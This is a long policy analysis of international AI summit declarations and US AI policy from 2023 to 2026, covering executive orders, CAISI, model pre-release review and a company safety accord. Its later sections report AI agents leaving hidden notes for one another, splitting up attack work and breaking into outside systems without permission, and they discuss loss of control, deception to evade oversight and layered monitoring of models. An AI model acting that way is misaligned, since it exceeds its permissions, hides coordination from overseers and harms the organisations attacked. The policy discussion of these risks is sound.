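The text is about spreading the benefits of AI, under the motto "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it. The nearest thing to either is in a short part on secure and trusted AI, and one clause there seems to come directly from the Bletchley declaration. In 2023 the signatories had called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of possible responses "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they wrote only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

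The only part of the declaration that applies to developers is a favourable mention of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a text of only a few pages. The declaration also lists many shared resources for other states: a charter on wider access to AI, a collection of successful uses that others can copy, a collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, and a network of scientific institutions. The signatories mostly "take note" of these. Nolan points out that they also avoided the awkward fact that the computing power and expertise for frontier models belong to a handful of economies and companies.

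The United States had refused to sign in Paris but probably accepted the New Delhi text because it had nothing to object to. The text doesn't contain the word "governance", and its signatories promised to respect national sovereignty. In a speech at the summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged countries to build their own capabilities on top of American technology. Although the joint text was about sharing with everyone, India also joined Pax Silica that week, an American-led alliance that seeks an advantage over China by securing the supply of chips and countering Chinese AI.

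In New Delhi, companies also promised to publish anonymous data on how people use their systems, and to test those systems better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. These promises are less demanding than the one companies made in Seoul, to withhold a model whose risks they could not control.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, was less pleased, saying that people had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but that none of it reached the official outcome.

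The choice of host probably shaped the declarations more than the number of signatories did. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France an action summit and India an impact summit, and each text reflects that emphasis. Group size explains part of the change at New Delhi, because 89 signatories will agree on less than 29 will. It does not explain Paris, where the text became vaguer about severe risk even though the two governments most likely to resist or sharpen it did not sign. The ministers at Seoul were almost as numerous as the signatories at Bletchley, yet they agreed on a more precise text. The declarations are therefore weak evidence of what any one government wants. They are better evidence of what governments will accept, and by 2026 no government with enough influence was insisting on a sentence about catastrophic risk.

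### The report that kept the subject

Bengio's "State of the Science" report became the *International AI Safety Report*, and it kept to the original subject while the declarations moved away from it. An interim version was ready for Seoul, where ministers noted its work towards a "shared evidence-based understanding" of frontier risks and looked forward to the full report before Paris. The first full edition came out in January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD had nominated experts to advise on it. The second edition followed in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

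Both editions sort the risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as lost jobs. Loss of control belongs to the second group, and its treatment barely changed between editions. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues found that existing systems could not yet escape human control and that experts disagreed sharply about whether later ones would. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. The 2026 edition repeated the judgement about existing systems.

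The evidence on biological weapons had become more worrying. The 2026 edition recorded that several companies had released models with extra safeguards during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. Ministers had described this danger in Seoul, and the companies' response roughly followed the Seoul commitments.

Governments therefore had an up-to-date account of severe risk before both the Paris and New Delhi summits, but neither summit's text refers to it. Lack of information can't be the reason. The report is designed to be easy to accept. Bengio and colleagues summarise evidence and recommend no policy, so a government can agree with every page and change nothing. In the RAND model of two racing countries, both know the size of the shared loss and may still race if the prize is big enough. A common report can bring their estimates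 of the loss closer together, but it doesn't reduce the prize.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on June 21 and 22, 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). The Swiss summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the organisers' two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and to encourage its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". This brings back the word "safe", but applies it to the use of AI rather than the building of frontier models. The organisers say the framework can accommodate new developments, and they plan consultations before the summit where governments, companies and researchers can press for other subjects.

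Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, will help shape the programme. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti indicated some of the government's interests in July 2026, at the first UN dialogue on AI governance. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he wanted developing countries to take part and governance to work in practice. He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats.

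Pressure from outside the summits may push the agenda further. In November 2026 the UN secretary-general urged countries to set up AI safety safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The Geneva summit falls seven months into that one-year period.

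## How did United States policy change between 2023 and 2025?

The United States signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023 but refused to sign the Paris declaration 15 months later, three weeks after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. The change in policy was only partly a shift from caution to competition. Biden also wanted the United States to stay ahead, and Trump kept more of Biden's testing policy than Vice President Vance's speech in Paris suggested.

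### Executive Order 14110, October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the Bletchley summit began. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he wrote that AI held "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" and that governing it safely had "the highest urgency". The first of its eight principles is that AI must be safe and secure, and the second is about innovation and competition, which Biden expected to "allow the United States to lead in AI". He also wanted the world's AI talent to come to the United States to study and to stay.

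The risks in the opening paragraph are mostly familiar social ones, such as fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, with national security at the end. Catastrophic risk comes in through a definition. A "dual-use foundation model" is a large general-purpose model that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Biden gave three examples:

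- making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control through deception or concealment.

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. The third example is loss of control, so American policy addressed that risk before the Bletchley Declaration did.

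The definition mattered because developers of such models had to report to the government. They had to describe what training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run), and how they protected those weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until official testing guidance existed, this included any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software attacks or whether the model could copy itself.

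Biden told the Commerce Department to define which models the duty covered. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters that could theoretically perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. A cluster of that size would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations at full capacity, or about a month at 40% of capacity. The government would thus learn about the largest training runs and where the next ones could happen.

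Biden applied the order to companies through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. The order's strongest requirement was therefore legally based on national defence, even though a model that could help make a biological weapon would endanger people in every country.

The duty was also narrow. A company had to report its test results, but the reporting section didn't require it to run tests, wait for permission or hold back a dangerous model. In the hypothetical case of the model with a 3% chance of disaster, the home government would have learned more about that risk but gained no new power to block the model.

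Biden also wanted American cloud companies to tell the government when foreigners used the companies' computers to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The concern was that foreign hackers would use American equipment.

Biden offered other countries more cooperation than later US policy did. The State Department was to lead work on a "strong international framework" for AI's risks and benefits, encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had made, and publish guidance on using AI in developing countries. Biden promised to promote safety principles "with other nations, including our competitors", and wrote that leadership was not measured "solely by the technological advancements our country makes". Some provisions offered less. The Department of Homeland Security was to address "cross-border and global AI risks to critical infrastructure",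 but its follow-up report to the president only had to cover risks to infrastructure in the United States.

### The National Security Memorandum, October 2024

A year later, Biden wrote much more openly about competition. His memorandum of October 24, 2024, which AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) reproduces in part, set out how military, intelligence and civilian agencies should use and protect AI. Its first objective was that the United States "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge* described the memorandum as an attempt to maintain any advantage over China and other nations.

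Biden already framed AI as a race, although he spoke of keeping an edge where Trump would speak of victory. He warned that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" if it didn't act with "responsible speed". He made it a national security priority to let skilled foreigners work in the United States, ordered a study of the American AI industry's competitive advantage, and told the intelligence agencies to look for weak points in the AI supply chain.

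In the memorandum, Biden also argued for treating advantage and shared safety as one project. American technological leadership, he wrote, "confers global benefits" because it lets like-minded partners work together against misuse and accidents. The argument has some merit, since a country with a comfortable lead has time to slow down and test. But it can also use the lead to go faster, and the memorandum did not require any company to choose testing.

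Biden made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for government testing before or after release. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, the institute was to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and whether a model could carry out malicious acts by itself or build other models that could. The Energy Department would handle nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency would run classified tests on cyberattacks. If the institute found that a model could seriously harm public safety, it would inform the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but it had no power to block the release.

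In the official text, published on GovInfo, Biden also compared the task ahead with the agreements that limit the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and wrote that AI would need "new global norms and coordination mechanisms". The State Department had 120 days to produce a strategy for this, including guidance on engaging competitors. That deadline fell in February 2025, and the deadline for testing two models fell in April. Both came after Donald Trump, who had promised to undo much of Biden's AI policy, took office.

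### The chip rule of January 2025

Export controls were the most forceful part of Biden's AI policy towards China. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train large models, and tightened the rules in the following years.

The Biden administration issued its widest export control rule on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. According to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" tightened existing controls and required export licences for most countries. It also put controls on the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. These were the first American export controls on model weights, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes.

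The rule served competitive advantage more directly than it served shared safety. A rival with fewer chips will find it harder to build any frontier model, dangerous or not. Keeping model weights from hostile actors also has some safety value, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards. But the rule did nothing to prevent a disaster caused by an American company at home, and it left developers free to publish a model's weights for anyone to download.

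On May 13, 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Steptoe's account of these reasons doesn't mention catastrophic risk. On chips, then, Biden was more restrictive than Trump.

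### Executive Order 14179, January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Executive Order 14179, which people often credit with the revocation, came three days later and set out what would replace Biden's approach.

Trump's 2025 executive order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). The only fault in AI systems that Trump named was "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He asked nothing specific of developers and offered nothing to other states.

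"Dominance" is a stronger word than "leadership", because it is hard for a country to dominate without others losing. Biden had counted building safeguards with other countries as part of leading, and a country can lead in that sense without anyone else losing.

Revoking an order doesn't automatically cancel what agencies have done under it, so in the new order Trump told three senior advisers to review the actions taken under Order 14110 and identify any that might hinder AI dominance. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions. If that took time, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

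The 2024 memorandum was eligible for this review because Biden had commissioned it in Order 14110. LawAI, a legal research institute, noted before Trump took office that he could rescind the memorandum on his first day, but that national security policy tends to carry over from one president to the next. Trump kept the memorandum until he replaced it in June 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The reporting duty for large training runs, by contrast, lost its basis as soon as he revoked Order 14110, which had created it.

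### America's AI Action Plan, July 2025

Order 14179 also called for an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025. Its introduction, signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, ends with the claim that "the AI race is America's to win". The plan has three pillars.

The first is innovation, which the White House mostly took to mean removing rules. Officials were to ask businesses which federal regulations hindered them, then revise or repeal those regulations. They were also to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to send AI-related money, and to review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden to see whether they unduly burdened AI companies.

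The plan's second pillar is infrastructure, under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" It covers faster permits for data centres and chip factories, a larger power grid, and high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies.

The third pillar, diplomacy and security, covers both the offer of American technology to allies and ways to keep advanced chips from adversaries. The White House proposed checking the location of chips to find out whether any had reached adversaries. It also wanted new controls on components of chip-making machines, and it was prepared to use tariffs against allies that sold adversaries products American companies were not allowed to sell them.

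The plan has no section on catastrophic risk, but four sets of measures deal with it:

- **Testing for national security threats.** CAISI was to carry out its tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks "in partnership with frontier AI developers".
- **Biosecurity.** The White House wanted to enforce its rule on DNA screening, because it didn't consider a voluntary promise enough. It also wanted suppliers to share data so that they could spot malicious buyers.
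- **Research on interpretability, control and robustness.** Interpretability means understanding why a model produces a given output. The military research agency DARPA was to lead a programme on this, on controlling AI systems and on making them harder to trick.
- **Emergency response.** Government and companies were to prepare for failures of AI systems, so that any damage to critical services would be small.

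In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that experts often can't explain a model's output. Researchers give this as one of their main reasons for fearing loss of control. Biden's 2023 executive order had included models that deceive people to escape their control in its definition of dual-use foundation models. In the 2025 plan, the White House was instead concerned that the armed forces couldn't rely on models they didn't understand.

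The plan mostly treats catastrophic risks as threats to the United States. It justifies testing partly as a way to find out what adversaries will soon have, and the emergency measures are for American services. The exception is biosecurity, where the danger comes from "malicious actors" of no particular nationality, and the White House called it "essential to work with allies and partners to ensure international adoption" of screening. If American suppliers turn away a suspicious customer, the customer can try a supplier abroad, so screening protects Americans only if other countries do it too. But the White House mentioned only allies and partners, which leaves out Chinese suppliers.

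In the plan, the White House also encouraged companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It saw "geostrategic value" in these models because they could become global standards. But once a company has published a model's weights, it can't take them back, and users can train away the safeguards. So testing before release matters most for these models, yet the White House let developers decide whether to release them without requiring a test first.

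### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed CAISI, four months after Britain removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. The American institute's tasks also changed between Biden's memorandum and Trump's plan.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, October 2024 | CAISI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
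| Tests with American developers | Voluntary, with a target of two models before release | In partnership with developers, with no target |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes, with nuclear risks left to the Energy Department | Yes, with help from other agencies |
| Models acting maliciously on their own | A named subject for tests | Not a named subject for tests, but part of a research programme on control |
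| Discrimination, privacy and free expression | Where appropriate | Not a named subject for tests |
| Models from rival countries | No specific task | Tests for hidden backdoors, foreign influence and Chinese Communist Party talking points |
| State of international competition | No specific task | Part of its assessments |

The core of the work continued under CAISI. The 2024 memorandum defined "AI safety" as reducing harm from malicious use, accidents and unintended behaviour, and "AI security" as protecting AI systems themselves from attack and theft. By those definitions, testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is safety work, and CAISI kept doing it without calling it that.

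The additions are about rivalry. The body Biden had told to examine dangerous abilities now also had to compare American models with those of adversaries and help collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects. The most important omission for shared risk is the explicit instruction to test whether models can act maliciously on their own. That instruction formally stood until Trump replaced the memorandum in 2026, but the plan gave officials little reason to prioritize it.

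### The Genesis Mission, November 2025

On November 24, 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to build a shared computing platform for AI in science. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which built the first atomic bombs.

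The comparison with the Manhattan Project makes the Genesis Mission sound more alarming than it is. The Manhattan Project was a secret wartime programme to make a weapon. The Genesis Mission combines federal research data with the national laboratories' supercomputers. Scientists would use them to train specialised models, and AI agents would test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. The Energy Department had to name at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear fusion, critical materials and biotechnology, and try to have the platform working on one of them within 270 days. The department's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American research. Most of this would be welcome in any country, and none of it required competing with China.

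The order addresses the risks of theft and unauthorised access. Outside partners must follow strict cybersecurity rules, obey export controls and pass vetting before they can use the platform. These rules would help keep a would-be terrorist away from a powerful biological model. But Trump didn't tell the Energy Department to check whether authorised users could make something dangerous with the new models or automated laboratories, or whether these could produce it by accident. Biden had set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data than for other models because of similar concerns.

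Other countries get one sentence, which tells officials to look for opportunities for international scientific collaboration "to the extent appropriate".

### The order against state AI laws, December 2025

With no federal rules for frontier developers, states became the main source of binding rules. In September 2025, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier that year, members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI but gave up after pushback, as CSET noted in its summary of the Action Plan.

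Trump then tried to replace state AI laws with a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard through the executive branch. Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* in the Federal Register (2025), presents state laws as an obstacle. Trump wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win.

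A president can't repeal a state law, so the order tries to pressure states through lawsuits and funding. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money, and other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Trump's advisers were also to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

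Under the order, that bill could not override state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI, and officials could add other topics. The list does not include catastrophic risk. The omission may not have been deliberate, since Trump's main example of a bad law was a Colorado one on discrimination. But a law that makes developers publish safety plans could face a challenge, and Trump used the order to ask the Commerce Department to look for disclosure rules that might violate the constitutional right to free speech.

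One clause of Trump's order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. A demanding standard might have restored some of what the government lost when he revoked Order 14110, but Trump's order didn't specify what developers would have to disclose or require the commission to adopt a standard.

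### The dispute over safety

The most serious criticism of the new approach is that the administration abandoned safety. Critics also complained that the Action Plan did large technology companies a big favour, as Edwards (2025) reported in *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation* when the plan came out. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* contrasted Biden's emphasis on safeguards and government expertise with Trump's reliance on the private sector.

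The end of the reporting duty is the best evidence for that charge. Under Order 14110, a company training a model above the threshold had to tell the government about it and share its test results. None of Trump's 2025 texts replaced this requirement, so officials had to rely on what companies chose to tell them. The Action Plan's testing programme has the same weakness, because a developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part.

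The administration replied that heavy rules would make America lose the race. In the plan, the White House wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In a White House (2025) press release, Secretary of State Rubio called winning "non-negotiable". The argument is that rules slow American companies, rivals without such rules catch up, and the winner sets the world's standards and gains the military benefits. The 2025 orders refer to "adversaries" in general, but the plan leaves little doubt that the main one is China.

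The strength of this reply depends on the rule. It would be strong against a law that made every developer wait months for a licence, but Biden's Order 14110 had no such requirement. It asked for reports from companies that were already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, and writing them would hardly have changed anyone's competitive position. The White House partly conceded this when it complained that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is an objection to rules that might have followed. The reply is stronger against 50 different sets of state rules, particularly for start-ups, although a law that applies only to the largest developers spares them.

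The critics' charge is also too broad. Biden never required pre-release testing, so Trump had no requirement to abolish. Trump kept a public body that tests AI systems for the most dangerous abilities, and he added research on controlling AI systems.

The change in attitude toward rivals may matter more in the long run. Biden restricted China's access to chips but also told his diplomats to plan for engaging competitors on safety. The Action Plan's section on international bodies is about countering Chinese influence in them. If a disaster could start in either country, this leaves the United States without a plan for one that starts in China.

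Views of the administration's later course also differ. Klare (2026) argues in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that two June 2026 directives marked a more careful approach after a period in which companies had "a relatively free hand". One of these directives is the memorandum that replaced Biden's. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), describes the same memorandum as a removal of safeguards.

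## What did the United States add in 2026?

Klare and EPIC could read the June 2026 directives in opposite ways partly because the Trump administration still refused to regulate AI companies but had begun asking to see their most capable models before release. In January, no federal rule required developers to tell the government about a new frontier model. By October, still without a new law, officials had shut down one company's models for 19 days, written a secret framework for reviewing others, and collected safety promises from six companies.

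### From the March recommendations to a cancelled signing

In March, the White House sent Congress its National Policy Framework for AI, a set of legislative recommendations that would override state AI laws. Its request on dangers to national security was mild. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a recommendation to "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry.

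In April, Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's ability to hack. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, whether a bank repairing its systems or a thief breaking into them. No federal rule covered the case, so Anthropic had to decide for itself. The next order Trump prepared addressed hacking but left out biological weapons, which Biden had also worried about. Mythos is therefore the most likely trigger for the order, although the Action Plan had already assigned cyber tests to CAISI.

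Trump had planned to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives, but he called off the event hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

The draft Trump rejected was itself voluntary. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a leaked version that proposed giving the government 90 days with a model. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who had co-signed the introduction to the Action Plan, was among the objectors. If American companies were six months ahead of their foreign rivals, as the leader is in Gan's model, a 90-day wait before release would use up half of that lead in the market, and a 30-day wait would use up a sixth. But a company could keep working on its next model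 during the wait, so it would lose sales rather than research time.

Trump signed a revised order on June 2, without a ceremony. The window was now 30 days.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The new order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", lets the government see a model before almost anyone else does, provided its developer agrees. The process has four steps:

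1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies write a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests that measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations. They had until August 1.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, developers can ask in advance whether a model they are working on is likely to qualify.
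3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days. After that, "trusted partners" such as companies that run critical infrastructure can use it.
4. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury Department collects the software flaws that companies and agencies find, and helps to get them repaired.

A power company could use such a model to find and fix a security flaw in its control software before attackers had access to the same model. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence.

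The White House fact sheet published with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, stresses that nobody may use the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, pre-clearance, or permitting requirement". A president would in any case need an existing law to compel companies. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions the Defense Production Act as one option. Biden had used that act to impose his reporting duty on companies, but Trump chose not to use it.

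Trump asked companies to voluntarily hand over their models, which Biden had never required. Biden had instead required them to report on their training runs and test results, so PPC Land's headline about Trump reviving an abolished safety review is slightly inaccurate.

He also changed how the government identifies a dangerous model. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than a published amount of computing power, so developers could calculate before training whether it would cover them. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, points out that companies can stay just below such a threshold, that better algorithms make it outdated, and that cheap additional training can give a model new abilities without crossing it. Testing what a model can do measures the danger more directly, but developers can't predict the result if the test is secret. De Mooy suggests publishing the kinds of ability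 that trigger a review and keeping only the tests classified. Export controls on encryption worked in a similar way, with public limits on key length and secret methods of assessment.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the order could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. It also noted that Trump had provided no new money. The Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse, which will hold information that hackers would want to steal.

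### Pressure without a licence

The government relied less on voluntary cooperation that summer than the order did. It used its export-control powers, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners, to make Anthropic suspend its frontier models for 19 days. De Mooy writes that customers discovered without warning that the government could cut off a supplier they depended on, with no published criteria or defined way to restore service.

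OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public only after two weeks of restricted access. By early August the government had approved about 100 organisations to use new models early, but had not published how it chose them. Early access is commercially valuable, so officials who choose which organisations get it have some control over who profits from AI, as well as who defends against it.

Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. "Licensing" is a slight overstatement, because a company could still legally release a model without asking, though the Anthropic case gave every other developer a reason to cooperate. Thierer's complaint about arbitrariness is harder to answer, because under a published licensing rule companies would at least have known what they had to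 do and how to appeal.

In May, Trump refused to sign a voluntary review because it might slow American companies. Within weeks, his administration had stopped a leading American company from offering its best models at all, which suggests that speed was not always his first priority.

### The unpublished framework

Officials presented the framework for early access to AI companies at the White House on August 4, three days after it was due. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others attended, and that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. The White House decided not to publish it. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so what outsiders know comes from leaks:

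- The framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and present a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions.
- Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies review it for up to 30 days.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment. The reviewers log access in detail, and the company's own employees have only limited use of the model.

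The restriction on employees is the most surprising part. Companies often use a model internally for months before selling it, and earlier proposals for AI rules tended to ignore that period, even though it can be dangerous. In early May, during tests of an unreleased model, OpenAI's AI agents working on security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. They then shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work, and the episode ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review that starts when a model is almost ready for launch comes too late to prevent this kind of incident.

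The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. This spares smaller American developers a review, though some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The omission is hard to justify on security grounds because users can easily remove an open model's safeguards. The open models that most worry Washington come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. But the government could still have asked American developers to submit their open models.

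Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for enforceable AI rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency in charge. De Mooy cites reports that, days after the June order, the administration told CAISI, the existing civilian agency, to stop publishing its assessments of models. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

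### The September order and the company accord

More break-ins by AI models came to light over the summer. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed one involving its own model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links these disclosures to the accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29.

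Trump also signed an executive order that day, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications. Neither Compton nor Mascellino describes any duty the order places on developers.

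The accord has more substance. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, though December reports list SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI. They agreed that a company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
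2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks use a similar arrangement, in which each layer is meant to catch what the one before it missed. The first layer should detect and stop a model that gets onto the internet during testing. If a faulty monitor misses the escape, the internal team or the auditor should find the fault, and the board committee can overrule managers who don't want to pay for the repair.

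The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. There are no penalties for now. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Trump praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and saying that it is very hard for somebody to come in and "get into these models" because they are so complex. The second remark is odd, because the agreement's third layer depends on outsiders getting into the models.

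The accord is weaker in one respect than the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, because none of its four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as designed without asking whether the company should have built the model. The auditor also depends on the company for its fee, a familiar problem in accounting.

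The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form its internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. These dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not how good the auditor is.

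### Whose risks the orders cover

The June order's stated purpose is still American leadership. In the fact sheet, the White House promised that Trump's approach would "ensure the United States continues to dominate globally". The risk the order addresses is a cyberattack on the United States. Its statement of policy, quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), is about hardening American systems against "external threats" and protecting American inventions from "exploitation and theft by adversaries".

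A government that considers only its own citizens has good reason to start there. In the invented example, the home government took too much risk because only a tenth of the losses fell at home. If its share of the losses had been seven-tenths, the same as its share of the gains, it would have made the same choice as a government that considered everyone. Attacks on American banks and hospitals are closer to that case than a pandemic is, because much more of the damage would stay in the United States.

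People abroad may still benefit, because if the clearinghouse gets widely used software repaired, everyone who installs the repair is safer. But the Congressional Research Service notes that agencies are also to assess how advanced models could help with offensive cyber operations. If an agency kept a flaw secret for its own attacks, the flaw would stay unrepaired in every country, including the United States.

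Neither the fact sheet nor the Congressional Research Service's summary of the June order mentions loss of control. The benchmark might reveal a model skilled enough to break out of a test environment, since that takes much the same ability as hacking into a bank. But Trump was concerned with people misusing AI. He told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use it to hack, and a model that breaks into a system on its own initiative can't be prosecuted. In the security memorandum he issued three days later, Trump asked that AI systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but only those that national security agencies adopt.

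The September order, as reported, changes a name and addresses no risk. Of the administration's 2026 texts on frontier models, the accord comes closest to addressing loss of control, through its clauses on alignment and unintended hacking. It also covers biological and chemical threats, which the June order's benchmark does not measure. The June order, which directs federal agencies, deals with attacks on American systems, while protection against the risks most likely to spread worldwide depends on companies' promises.

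According to these accounts, neither order offers anything to other countries, which the June fact sheet mentions only as adversaries or competitors. Harm had already occurred abroad by then, as one of the break-ins that OpenAI disclosed was into the systems of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Trump left any dealings with China on the subject to his summits with Xi Jinping.

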